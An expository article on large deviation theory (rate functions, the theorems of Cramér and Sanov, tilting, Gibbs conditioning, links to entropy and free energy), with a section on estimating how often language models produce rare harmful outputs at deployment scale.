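# Large deviation theory: rare fluctuations, the descriptions that miss them, and rare failures of neural networks

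## Averages, fluctuations and why rare events matter

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability theory that studies how likely systems with many random parts are to produce outcomes far from the average. In most of the cases it covers, that probability shrinks exponentially as the number of parts grows, and the theory provides ways to calculate the exponent, called the rate function. Harald Cramér began the subject in the 1930s. Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, and separately Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, developed it into a general theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Touchette (2009) argues in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* that physicists have used the theory for over a century, since every calculation of an entropy is in effect a large deviation calculation. Statisticians, engineers and people in finance also use it, and in the last few years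 researchers have begun to apply its tools to the text that AI systems produce.

### Two theorems about averages

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number that comes up on a die. Its distribution assigns a probability to each value. Its mean is the average of the values weighted by those probabilities, and its standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Two random variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. An independent sample is a set of draws from a single distribution, each independent of the rest.

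Suppose a box of gas contains n molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, independently of the others. Counting the molecules on the left is then mathematically the same as counting heads in n tosses of a fair coin. If we assign 1 to each molecule on the left and 0 to each on the right, the fraction on the left is the average of n random variables, each with mean 1/2.

By the law of large numbers, the probability that the average of an independent sample falls outside any fixed margin around the mean, however narrow, goes to zero as the sample grows. So the molecules in a large box of gas split almost evenly between its two halves. The law doesn't specify how fast the probability falls. The chance that at least 60% of the molecules are in the left half is about 2.8% for 100 molecules and about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000, but the law would also hold if the second figure were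 0.28%. The usual short proof doesn't help much, because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound that uses only the standard deviation. For 1,000 molecules, the inequality gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the chance of an imbalance at least this large in either direction, which is about 90 million times the actual probability.

The central limit theorem describes the size and shape of ordinary fluctuations. If a single draw has standard deviation σ, the average of n draws typically differs from the mean by about σ/√n, and for large n its distribution approaches a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) of that width. For the gas, the width is 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points with 100 molecules and half a point with 10,000. The approximation is very accurate near the centre. It gives a 2.9% probability of finding 60 or more of 100 molecules on the left, while the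 exact probability is 2.8%.

The central limit theorem does not guarantee that the bell curve is accurate in the far tails. The probability that all 100 molecules are on the left is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. This outcome lies ten standard deviations from the mean, where the bell curve gives about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, ten million times too high. The error grows with the sample size, and for 1,000 molecules all on the left, the bell curve overestimates the probability by a factor of about 10⁸². According to Touchette, the central limit theorem and large deviation theory agree when the average deviates by an amount of order 1/√n, but the theorem gives no useful information about much larger deviations.

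The bell curve can also err in the other direction, making rare outcomes look far too rare. Touchette gives the example of a distribution whose density falls off as a power of the distance from zero, quickly enough for the standard deviation to be finite. The central limit theorem holds, but the probability of a large average decays more slowly than any exponential in n. Two systems can therefore have the same mean, standard deviation and limiting bell curve, and still differ enormously in how often extreme events happen.

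### Coarse descriptions

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A complete description of its state at one moment needs three coordinates and three components of momentum for each molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Physicists write this list as a symbol, as *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) does at the outset, but nobody works with the entries. An engineer describes the gas by its density and its temperature, which in a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy per molecule. This description is called coarse, or macroscopic, because a few averaged quantities replace the microscopic detail.

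Such a drastic reduction works because of the law of large numbers. In the litre of air, on the assumptions above, the fraction of molecules in the left half has a standard deviation of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which no ordinary instrument could detect. Almost all the arrangements compatible with a given density and temperature look the same when described by averages. Equations that relate these averages to each other, such as those for diffusion or heat conduction, can therefore predict what the gas will do next without using the list.

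This argument covers only typical behaviour. Burenev and colleagues describe a metal rod with one end touching something hot and the other touching something cold. Heat flows along the rod at a rate that looks constant, and the standard equation gives that rate. A finer measurement would show the heat current fluctuating around it. The chance that the current, averaged over an hour, say, is twice its usual value depends on motions that the coarse description averages away, so it is not obvious that the chance can be calculated from that description alone. In some systems the coarse description is enough with a little extra information, but in others it isn't.

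### Rarity and the number of trials

Whether a small probability matters depends on how often the event has a chance to happen. Suppose the molecules in the box are rearranged at random a billion times a second. The average wait until all of them are on the left is about one second with 30 molecules and about 40 trillion years with 100.

Let p be the probability of an event on one try and n the number of independent tries. The expected count, or average number of occurrences, is np. The chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly 1 − exp(−np) when p is small. For an event with probability one in a million, the expected count over a million tries is exactly one, but the chance of at least one occurrence is only about 63%. The event never occurs in the other 37% of cases, and the cases with two or more occurrences bring the average up to one.

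| Tries at p = 10⁻⁶ | Expected count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of events and the probability of at least one are nearly equal when the expected number is small, so they are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates them in a footnote about an AI model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would indeed produce one harmful answer a day on average, but this is not the chance of at least one, because the approximation fails once the expected number approaches one. The paper's broader point, that such answers will occur in large-scale use, does not depend on this error.

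When people can tolerate individual failures, the expected count measures the total damage. When a failure must never happen, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which, unlike the expected count, depends on whether the tries are independent. For example, if failures are impossible on 99 days out of 100 and have probability 10⁻⁴ per try on the remaining day, a million tries a day still produce a long-run average of one failure a day. But a day picked at random has only a 1% chance of containing any failures, and the bad day contains about a hundred.

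### Language models as random processes

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical parameters that developers fit to data. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response is therefore the path of a random process, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) analyses it as physicists analyse the trajectory of a fluctuating system. The network consists of a series of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into the next. These intermediate vectors, called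 activations, are a fixed function of the text so far, so all the randomness comes from drawing tokens. The last layer gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1 the draws follow the model's own distribution. When T is close to zero, they almost always pick the top-scoring token, and raising T spreads them more evenly. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula, with energies in place of scores, describes a system in contact with a heat bath.

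Because an exponential is never zero, every possible string of tokens has some positive probability, including harmful ones, unless the operator cuts off the less probable tokens, as some do. The remaining question about a harmful response is how small its probability is, and developers work hard to make it small. Dorman and colleagues point out that many freshly trained models frequently produce undesirable text, and that later rounds of training make it improbable, which moves it into the tails of the distribution.

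The number of tries is very large. Users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The figure has probably grown since, as OpenAI now claims more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). At the 2025 volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. This is the arithmetic behind the warning in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) that such behaviours can occur thousands of times daily. Evaluations before release are many orders of magnitude smaller. A typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).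 A test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of catching the one-in-a-million behaviour even once. A clean result doesn't rule out much more common failures either, since a model that fails on average three times per thousand queries would still show no failures in such a test about one time in twenty.

These calculations assume that every message carries the same risk, which is false, since a request for a recipe and a request for a poison carry different risks. Jones and colleagues instead give each query i its own probability pᵢ of producing a bad output. The chance of at least one bad output is then one minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ), and they find that a few queries with unusually large pᵢ often account for much of the risk. The risk therefore depends on the mix of queries as well as their number. One main reason to study rare failures, according to *Low probability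 estimation* (Hilton, 2025), is that a failure that is extremely rare on today's inputs can become much more likely when the inputs change.

Training and ordinary testing are poorly suited to detecting any of this because both work with averages. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of error, averaged over many examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can fail to control the probability of rare and very harmful events. A benchmark score is also an average, usually over one or a few responses per question. If one model fails once in a million answers and another once in a billion, each would get full marks on a 1,000-question benchmark at least 99.9% of the time, although in wide use the first would fail a thousand times as often.

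Similar questions arise for the gas and for the language model. For the gas, how small is the probability that 60% of the molecules gather on the left, and how does it change with n? When they do gather there, does it happen through slight shifts in a great many molecules or through one large disturbance? Could someone work out either answer from only the density, the temperature and the equations that connect them? For the language model, Dorman and colleagues ask how likely rare outputs are, what they look like and how to reach them efficiently.

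A similar question about coarse descriptions arises for neural networks, because researchers often explain a network by a list of features fitted to its activations on typical inputs. The Alignment Research Center imagines a feature for "lethality", which would carry a lot of information about the chance of catastrophe but be almost useless for describing everyday behaviour. A method that rewards accuracy on typical inputs would therefore probably omit it.

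It is uncertain how far the theory applies to neural networks. Its simplest theorems assume many independent parts, and its extensions mostly require the dependence between parts to be weak or to have a simple structure. In a language model, each token can depend on all the text before it, and it is not clear which quantity should play the role of n.

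## How probabilities of large deviations shrink: the rate function

The chance that at least 60% of the gas molecules are in the left half of the box is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000 molecules and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 2,000. Doubling the number of molecules doubles the number of zeros after the decimal point, from 9 to 18. The probability shrinks roughly like exp(−cn), where n is the number of molecules and c is a constant, here about 0.0201. More lopsided splits have larger constants, such as 0.193 for 80% on the left and 0.693 for all of them. The rate function gives this constant for every possible outcome.

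### The large deviation principle

Let Aₙ be a random quantity in a system of size n, such as the fraction of n molecules on the left. In its simplest form, the large deviation principle holds for Aₙ if the limit

I(a) = lim −(1/n) ln P(Aₙ ≈ a), as n → ∞,

exists, where Aₙ ≈ a means that Aₙ lies in a very small interval around a. Burenev and colleagues write the same condition as P(Aₙ ≈ a) = exp(−nI(a) + o(n)), where o(n) stands for any correction that grows more slowly than n. They also require that I is not zero everywhere or infinite everywhere, because it would then carry no information.

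An event such as "at least 60% on the left" covers a range of outcomes (60%, 61% and so on), so its probability is a sum of terms that shrink at different exponential rates. As n grows, the term with the smallest rate becomes much larger than the others. With 1,000 molecules, a count of exactly 610 on the left is about 70 times less likely than exactly 600. The probability that Aₙ lands in a set B is therefore, to leading order, exp(−n × the smallest value of I in B).

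The full definition, which Touchette gives in an appendix, replaces the single limit by two bounds and allows for rates of decay other than n. The sequence Aₙ satisfies the large deviation principle with rate function I and speed vₙ, where the vₙ are positive numbers that grow without limit, if

- for every closed set C, lim sup (1/vₙ) ln P(Aₙ in C) ≤ −inf I over C;
- for every open set O, lim inf (1/vₙ) ln P(Aₙ in O) ≥ −inf I over O.

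A closed set includes all its boundary points, and an open set includes none of them. "Inf" is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever there is one. I must be non-negative and must not jump upwards at a single point. The coin shows why the lower bound covers only open sets. The fraction of heads is a ratio of whole numbers, so the probability that it equals 1/√2 is zero for every n. Since I(1/√2) is finite, the lower bound fails for that single point. It still holds for any open interval around 1/√2, because the fraction of heads can come arbitrarily close to that value.

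The speed is n for molecules and coins. Burenev and colleagues list other cases. The speed is usually T for a quantity averaged over a time T, and it is TV for the heat current through a metal rod, averaged over a time T and a volume V. It is 1/ε for a particle that weak noise of variance ε pushes over a barrier, and N² for the fraction of eigenvalues of a random N × N matrix that lie above some threshold.

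The central limit theorem covers deviations of order 1/√n, whose probabilities approach fixed values as n grows. For any large n, the average lies more than one of its standard deviations above the mean about 16% of the time. A large deviation is a fixed distance from the mean, and its probability shrinks as n grows.

Extreme value theory concerns the largest of many draws, whereas Cramér and his successors studied the average. Suppose customers' waiting times at a counter are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute. The probability that the longest wait among n customers is below ln n + x minutes approaches exp(−e⁻ˣ) as n grows. With a million customers, the longest wait is typically about 14 minutes. By contrast, the probability that the *average* wait reaches two minutes is roughly exp(−0.307n), or about 10⁻¹³³⁰⁰⁰ for a million customers.

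### The Chernoff bound and Cramér's theorem

We can derive an upper bound on such probabilities in three steps. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from a distribution with mean μ, let Sₙ be their average, and let a be a value above μ. E denotes an average over all the randomness.

1. Pick any k > 0. The quantity exp(nk(Sₙ − a)) is at least 1 whenever Sₙ ≥ a, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that Sₙ ≥ a, so P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−nka) E[exp(nkSₙ)].
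2. Since nSₙ is the sum of the draws, exp(nkSₙ) is a product with one factor exp(kXᵢ) for each draw. For independent draws the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so E[exp(nkSₙ)] = exp(nλ(k)), where λ(k) = ln E[exp(kX)].
3. Combining the two gives P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n[ka − λ(k)]). This holds for every positive k, so the best bound comes from the k that makes ka − λ(k) as large as possible.

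The result is the Chernoff bound, P(Sₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−nI(a)), with I(a) = max over k of {ka − λ(k)}. Here λ is the cumulant generating function of a single draw, and I is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of λ. Where λ is smooth and strictly convex, this is the ordinary Legendre transform, which can be computed by solving λ′(k) = a for k and substituting the solution into ka − λ(k). The bound holds for every n. For the probability that 600 or more of 1,000 molecules are on the left, it gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, about 13 times the true value. Chebyshev's inequality was too high by a factor of tens of millions.

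By Cramér's theorem, no better exponent is possible. *Large deviation techniques applied to systems with long-range interactions*, by Barré, Bouchet and colleagues, uses a version of the theorem that requires E[exp(kX)] to be finite for every k. The average Sₙ then satisfies the large deviation principle with speed n and the rate function I above. The Chernoff bound gives the upper bound in this principle. The usual proof of the lower bound reweights the distribution of X so that the rare average becomes typical, a technique the next section covers.

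A more general theorem by Richard Ellis relaxes the condition on k. It covers the waiting times, for which λ(k) = −ln(1 − k) is finite only for k below 1, and gives I(s) = s − 1 − ln s. Setting s = 2 gives the figure 0.307 for an average of two minutes. For distributions with power-law tails, λ(k) is infinite for every positive k, so the Chernoff bound is useless.

### The fair coin

Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. Then λ(k) = ln[(1 + eᵏ)/2], the equation λ′(k) = a has the solution k = ln[a/(1 − a)], and

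I(a) = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

For 90% heads, k = ln 9 ≈ 2.197 and λ(k) = ln 5 ≈ 1.609, so I = 0.9 × 2.197 − 1.609 ≈ 0.368 per toss. The number k is also the slope of I at a, so near 90% heads, each further head makes the outcome about eᵏ = 9 times less likely. In 100 tosses, 90 heads is exactly 9.1 times as likely as 91.

Close to the mean, any rate function of this kind is approximately a parabola, I(a) ≈ (a − μ)²/(2σ²), because λ′(0) = μ and λ″(0) = σ². This is the exponent of the bell curve. For the coin it equals 2(a − ½)², which gives 0.32 at 90% heads, while the true value is 0.368. Over 100 tosses the difference adds up to 4.8 in the exponent, so the Gaussian exponent makes 90 heads about exp(4.8) ≈ 120 times too likely.

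| Heads in 100 tosses | I per toss | Gaussian exponent per toss | exp(−100 I) | Same with Gaussian exponent | Exact chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| 70 | 0.0823 | 0.0800 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 80 | 0.193 | 0.180 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 90 | 0.368 | 0.320 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

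From 60 to 90 heads, the exact probability falls by a factor of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. Over that range, exp(−100 I) is five to eight times too high, while the Gaussian version's error grows from a factor of 5 to more than 800.

### Histograms, dependence and exponential averages

Sanov's theorem extends the result from averages to whole histograms. Roll a die n times, and let lⱼ be the fraction of rolls that show face j, whose true probability is pⱼ. For large n,

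P(histogram ≈ l) ≈ exp(−nD), with D = Σ lⱼ ln(lⱼ/pⱼ).

D is the relative entropy of l with respect to p, which is the average of log(l/p) over outcomes drawn from l. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under l but zero probability under p. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution and, in its simplest version, finitely many possible outcomes. Burenev and colleagues note that Ludwig Boltzmann made the same calculation for gas particles with a discrete set of energies about 80 years before Ivan Sanov.

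A histogram determines the average, so Cramér's theorem follows from Sanov's. The rate of an average is the smallest relative entropy among the histograms that have this average. Touchette gives the general rule, called the contraction principle. If a quantity B is a continuous function of a quantity A, the rate of B at a value b is the smallest rate among all the values of A that produce b. For example, suppose a third of the rolls are sixes. If the other five faces share the remaining rolls equally, the relative entropy is 0.082. If all the remaining rolls are ones, it is 1.155. The equal split has the smallest relative entropy of any histogram in which a third of the rolls are sixes, so the rate of the event is 0.082.

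Both theorems need independent draws. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem does without independence by working with the scaled cumulant generating function,

λ(k) = lim (1/n) ln E[exp(nkAₙ)],

which makes sense for any sequence Aₙ. If this limit exists and has a derivative at every real k, then Aₙ satisfies the large deviation principle, and the rate function is again the Legendre–Fenchel transform of λ. For averages of independent draws, λ reduces to the function in Cramér's theorem. For dependent ones, the hard part is to compute it.

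In a Markov chain, each step depends only on the one before, and λ(k) is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. For a sticky coin that repeats its last result with probability 3/4, heads and tails are still equally common in the long run, and the matrix is two-by-two. Its largest eigenvalue is ½[t + √(t² − 2eᵏ)], where t = ¾(1 + eᵏ). Solving λ′(k) = 0.9 numerically gives a rate of 0.132 per toss for 90% heads, compared with 0.368 for an ordinary coin. Over 100 tosses, this raises the leading estimate of the probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Two systems with the same long-run average can therefore differ by ten orders of magnitude in the probability of a rare event, only because their successive steps depend on each other differently.

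Varadhan's lemma runs in the other direction, from a known rate function to averages of exponentials. If Aₙ satisfies the large deviation principle with speed n and f is a bounded continuous function, then

E[exp(nf(Aₙ))] ≈ exp(n × max over a of {f(a) − I(a)}).

The lemma also covers many unbounded functions under further conditions. It applies to random vectors and random functions as well as single numbers, and it does not require I to be convex.

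The lemma shows how a rare outcome can determine an average. Suppose a gambler's stake triples with each head of a fair coin and stays the same with each tail. After 100 tosses, the typical stake has grown by a factor of 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. The average factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, nearly two million times larger. Here f(a) = a ln 3, and f(a) − I(a) is largest at a = 3/4. Sequences with about 75 heads therefore account for most of the average, although the chance of 75 or more heads is below one in three million.

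### Entropy and free energy

The rate function for a fair coin can be found by counting. All 2ⁿ sequences of n tosses are equally likely, and the number with a fraction a of heads grows like exp(ns(a)), where s(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability of that fraction, so I(a) = ln 2 − s(a). Barré and colleagues treat the coins as a chain of spins, tiny magnets that point up or down and do not affect each other. Then s(a) is the physicist's entropy per spin, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, and the rate function is a constant minus this entropy.

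The same relation holds for an isolated system whose particles interact, provided that the relevant limits exist. Let u be its fixed energy per particle and m some coarse quantity, such as the density in the left half. If s(u, m) is the entropy per particle of all arrangements with these values, and s(u) its maximum over m, then

P(m) ≈ exp(−n[s(u) − s(u, m)]).

This is Albert Einstein's fluctuation formula in the language of large deviations. Equilibrium is the value of m at which the bracket vanishes, and the more a fluctuation lowers the entropy, the less probable it is. The important part of the formula is that the logarithm of the probability grows in proportion to the number of particles, because, as Touchette points out, any probability can be written as an exponential by taking its logarithm.

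In a system that exchanges energy with a heat bath at temperature T, each microscopic state with total energy H has a probability proportional to exp(−βH), where β = 1/T. To normalise these probabilities, physicists sum exp(−βH) over all states and call the result the partition function. Up to a constant factor, the sum is the average of exp(nkh), where h is the energy per particle and k = −β. Its logarithm per particle is therefore a scaled cumulant generating function. With the opposite sign, and apart from a constant, it is the free energy φ(β). (Textbooks usually divide this by β.) Varadhan's lemma then gives

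φ(β) = min over u of {βu − s(u)}.

This is the principle of minimum free energy. Each low-energy state has a larger weight, but there are more high-energy states, and the equilibrium energy balances these two effects by minimizing βu − s(u). The rate function for other energies is βu − s(u) − φ(β), where φ(β) is this minimum.

These identities do not explain why entropy increases. In *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, Landsman (2026) treats classical entropy as originating in fluctuations around equilibrium and distinguishes it from thermodynamic entropy, which he describes as an equilibrium concept. He leaves the second law out of the course and considers even its formulation poorly understood.

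### When two outcomes are typical

All the rate functions so far are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with 10%, and tosses it n times. Fractions of heads near 0.9 and near 0.1 are both typical, so I is zero at 0.9 and at 0.1. Between them it rises to 0.511 at an even split, which would be very untypical for either coin, so this rate function is not convex.

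The Legendre–Fenchel transform always produces convex functions, so it cannot reproduce the ridge. In this example, λ(k) has a kink at k = 0, so the Gärtner–Ellis theorem does not apply. The chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, but the transform of λ is zero from 0.1 to 0.9, wrongly implying that an even split is not exponentially rare.

In physics, two valleys of equal depth are a sign of phase coexistence: two phases, such as liquid and vapour at the boiling point, are equally probable. Barré and colleagues study a model in which each spin has three possible states and interacts equally with all the others. In contact with a heat bath, the model has an abrupt transition. At the transition temperature, which can be calculated exactly, the free energy is the same for an even split between the three states and for a split of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. Isolated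 at a fixed energy, the same model passes smoothly through the energies in between, and over part of that range its temperature falls as its energy rises. The entropy is convex there, so the free energy gives no information about these states.

The forces in the two-dimensional Ising model are short-range, since spins on a flat grid interact only with their neighbours. At low temperature, the spins are either mostly up or mostly down. Between these two magnetisations, the rate function at speed n is flat, with no ridge. The grid can reach an intermediate magnetisation by dividing into an "up" region and a "down" region, and only the spins along the border add energy. The border's length grows like √n, so the probability decays like exp(−b√n) for some constant b. Touchette warns against treating every value in the flat stretch as typical, since the finer principle with speed √n determines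 which values are typical. He adds that long-range forces are necessary, but not sufficient, for a nonconcave entropy in the limit of large n. A kink in λ alone does not show whether the rate function has a ridge or a flat stretch.

### What the exponent leaves out

A rate function gives only the leading exponent of a probability. For exactly 90 heads in 100 tosses, exp(−nI) gives 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the true probability is 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁷. The missing prefactor is approximately 1/√(2πna(1 − a)), or 0.133, and including it brings the estimate to within about 1% of the true value. Such corrections are often easy to find for independent draws, but for dependent systems they can be much harder to calculate than the rate function.

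The theory is also asymptotic. Probabilities of exp(−0.1n) and exp(−0.1n + √n), defined for n of 100 or more, both have a rate of exactly 0.1, because √n is negligible next to n in the limit. At n = 100, however, the first is about 0.00005 and the second is 1. The Chernoff bound avoids this problem because it holds at every n, but it is only an upper bound, and the derivation above relies on independence. In other cases, applying a rate function to a system of fixed size requires a separate estimate of the error. Even an error of 0.01 per particle in the estimated rate puts the probability for 1,000 particles off by a factor of about 22,000.

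## What a system looks like when a rare event has happened

A hundred throws of a fair die usually average about 3.5. Suppose they average at least 4.5 instead. There could have been more sixes and fewer of every other face, no ones or twos at all, or a gradual shift from the low faces to the high ones. Large deviation theory gives the probability of the event, and the same calculation shows which of these patterns to expect.

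### The least unlikely way

Suppose an event can happen in K mutually exclusive ways, and way i has probability exp(−ncᵢ), where n is the size of the system and cᵢ is the rate for that way. The probability of the event is the sum of these K terms, which is at least as large as the largest term and at most K times as large. The event's rate therefore lies between c − (ln K)/n and c, where c is the smallest of the cᵢ. If K is fixed, or grows only like a power of n, then (ln K)/n goes to zero as n grows, and the event's rate is that of its most likely way. Burenev and colleagues call this the Laplace principle and use the same argument for integrals.

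When a rare event happens in a large system, it almost always happens in the most likely of the possible ways. Suppose an event can happen in two ways, with probabilities e^(−0.30n) and e^(−0.32n) in a system of n parts. The first way accounts for 55% of occurrences at n = 10, 88% at n = 100, and all but two in a billion at n = 1,000.

A "way" here must mean a group of microscopic outcomes. In 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence is all heads, but getting exactly 90 heads is about 5,000 times as likely, because 17 trillion sequences contain 90 heads. For dice, a suitable group is all the sequences with the same histogram. A hundred throws have about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ possible sequences but only 97 million possible histograms, and the number of histograms for n throws grows only like n⁵. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of a histogram decays exponentially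 with n, at a rate equal to its relative entropy with respect to the fair die. Among histograms that average at least 4.5, we should therefore expect the one with the smallest relative entropy.

### Exponential tilting

To find this histogram, multiply the probability p(x) of each value x by exp(kx), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(kx) p(x) / E[exp(kX)].

This operation is called exponential tilting. A positive k makes large values more likely, and a negative k makes small ones more likely. The tilted distribution has mean λ′(k), where λ is the cumulant generating function, so the k that gives mean a is the same k that appears in the rate function.

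Write D(r‖p) for the relative entropy of r with respect to p. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, shows that every distribution r with mean a satisfies

D(r‖p) = D(r‖pₖ) + D(pₖ‖p).

Relative entropy is never negative, so among distributions q with mean a, the tilted distribution pₖ has the smallest D(q‖p). This minimum, D(pₖ‖p), equals ka − λ(k), the rate in Cramér's theorem.

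For a die with an average of 4.5, k is about 0.371, so each face is 45% more likely than the next lower one. The table compares the tilted die's probabilities with the exact probabilities for a single throw of a fair die, given that two throws total 9 or ten throws total 45.

| Face | Fair die | Given 9 in 2 throws | Given 45 in 10 throws | Tilted die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
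| 2 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.176 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.334 | 0.347 |

The rate function at an average of 4.5 is about 0.178 per throw, so for 100 throws the leading estimate of the probability is exp(−17.8), or about 2 in 100 million. The exact probability of an average of at least 4.5 is about 12 times smaller, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, because the estimate leaves out the prefactor.

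The other two explanations are much less likely. Ten each of the faces from one to five and 50 sixes also average 4.5, but this histogram has a relative entropy of 0.294 per throw with respect to a fair die and is about 87,000 times less likely than the most likely one. An even split among the top four faces has a relative entropy of 0.405 per throw and is about 260 million times less likely.

When the throws of a fair die total 450, they look like throws of a tilted die because tilting multiplies the probability of a whole sequence by a factor that depends only on its total. Sequences that total 450 therefore keep the same relative probabilities, so given that total, the throws of the two dice have the same distribution. A total of 450 is ordinary for the tilted die, so conditioning on it barely changes the distribution of any one throw. The same factor gives the lower bound in Cramér's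 theorem and is the basis of a method for estimating small probabilities by simulation.

### The Gibbs conditioning principle

The general result is the Gibbs conditioning principle. Yu's version makes three assumptions:

- The draws are independent and have the same distribution P.
- The event depends only on the histogram, and any mixture of allowed histograms is also allowed. (This makes the set of allowed histograms convex.)
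- The smallest relative entropy is the same whether or not the boundary of the allowed set counts as part of it.

Given the event, the distribution of any one draw then converges, as n grows, to Q*, the allowed distribution closest to P in relative entropy. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, any fixed number of draws, such as the first five, behave in the limit like independent draws from Q*, according to *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced*. The third assumption excludes events that are too narrow, such as the average of a continuous quantity taking an exact value. *Deviations bounds and conditional principles for thin sets* covers some of these events with bounds that hold at finite n.

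The proof is short. Let Qₙ be the distribution of a single draw given the event.

1. The relative entropy of the conditioned sequence with respect to n ordinary draws is −ln P(event). Since ordinary draws are independent, this is at least n D(Qₙ‖P).
2. Qₙ is an average of allowed histograms, so it is itself allowed. For a convex set, the equation for tilted distributions becomes an inequality, D(Qₙ‖P) ≥ D(Qₙ‖Q*) + D(Q*‖P).
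3. Together these give D(Qₙ‖Q*) ≤ −(1/n) ln P(event) − D(Q*‖P). By Sanov's theorem, the right-hand side goes to zero.

The last inequality also limits the error at finite n. For the die, D(Qₙ‖Q*) is at most 0.025 after 100 throws and 0.0005 after 10,000.

*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) makes the stronger but false claim that the relative entropy between the whole conditioned sequence and n independent draws from Q* goes to zero. For the die, this relative entropy is about 1.7 for 100 throws and 3.9 for 10,000, and only the relative entropy per throw goes to zero. The total of 100 independent throws of the tilted die has a standard deviation of 15, while the total of 100 fair throws, given that it is at least 450, is between 450 and 460 about 98% of the time.

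The principle is exact for every n when the event is that every draw falls in some set A. The draws then remain independent, and each follows P restricted to A. *The concentration game* (2026) gives the event's negative log-probability as −ln P(A) per draw. For a die that never shows a one or a two, the restricted distribution is an even split among the top four faces. Its mean is also 4.5, so the histogram to expect depends on what we know about the event besides the average.

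A similar result holds when the draws depend on each other. Burenev and colleagues explain that a Markov chain with a rare average behaves, over long times, like another Markov chain. Take the sticky coin that repeats its last result with probability 3/4. If 90% of its tosses come up heads, it behaves like a coin that repeats heads with probability 0.93 and tails with probability 0.39. The average run of heads lengthens from four tosses to about 15, and the average run of tails shortens from four to fewer than two. For systems driven by weak noise, the corresponding question is which path the system most probably takes to the rare event.

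### From a fixed energy to a temperature

Now suppose the six faces are energy levels of a molecule, with energies from 1 to 6 in some unit, and n such molecules share a fixed total energy. Statistical mechanics assigns equal probability to every arrangement with this total energy, just as a fair die gives equal probability to every sequence with a given total. If the molecules interact only enough to exchange energy, the conditioning principle applies, so for large n the chance that a given molecule has energy ε is proportional to exp(−βε), where β = −k.

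This is the canonical distribution, which describes a system in contact with a heat bath. Here the other molecules are the bath, and β is the inverse temperature. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions* (2019) obtains this distribution as a limit of conditional probabilities. If the mean energy is 2.5, the probabilities are those of the tilted die in reverse order, and the temperature is about 2.7 units. A mean energy of 4.5 gives a negative temperature, which is possible here because a molecule's energy has an upper limit.

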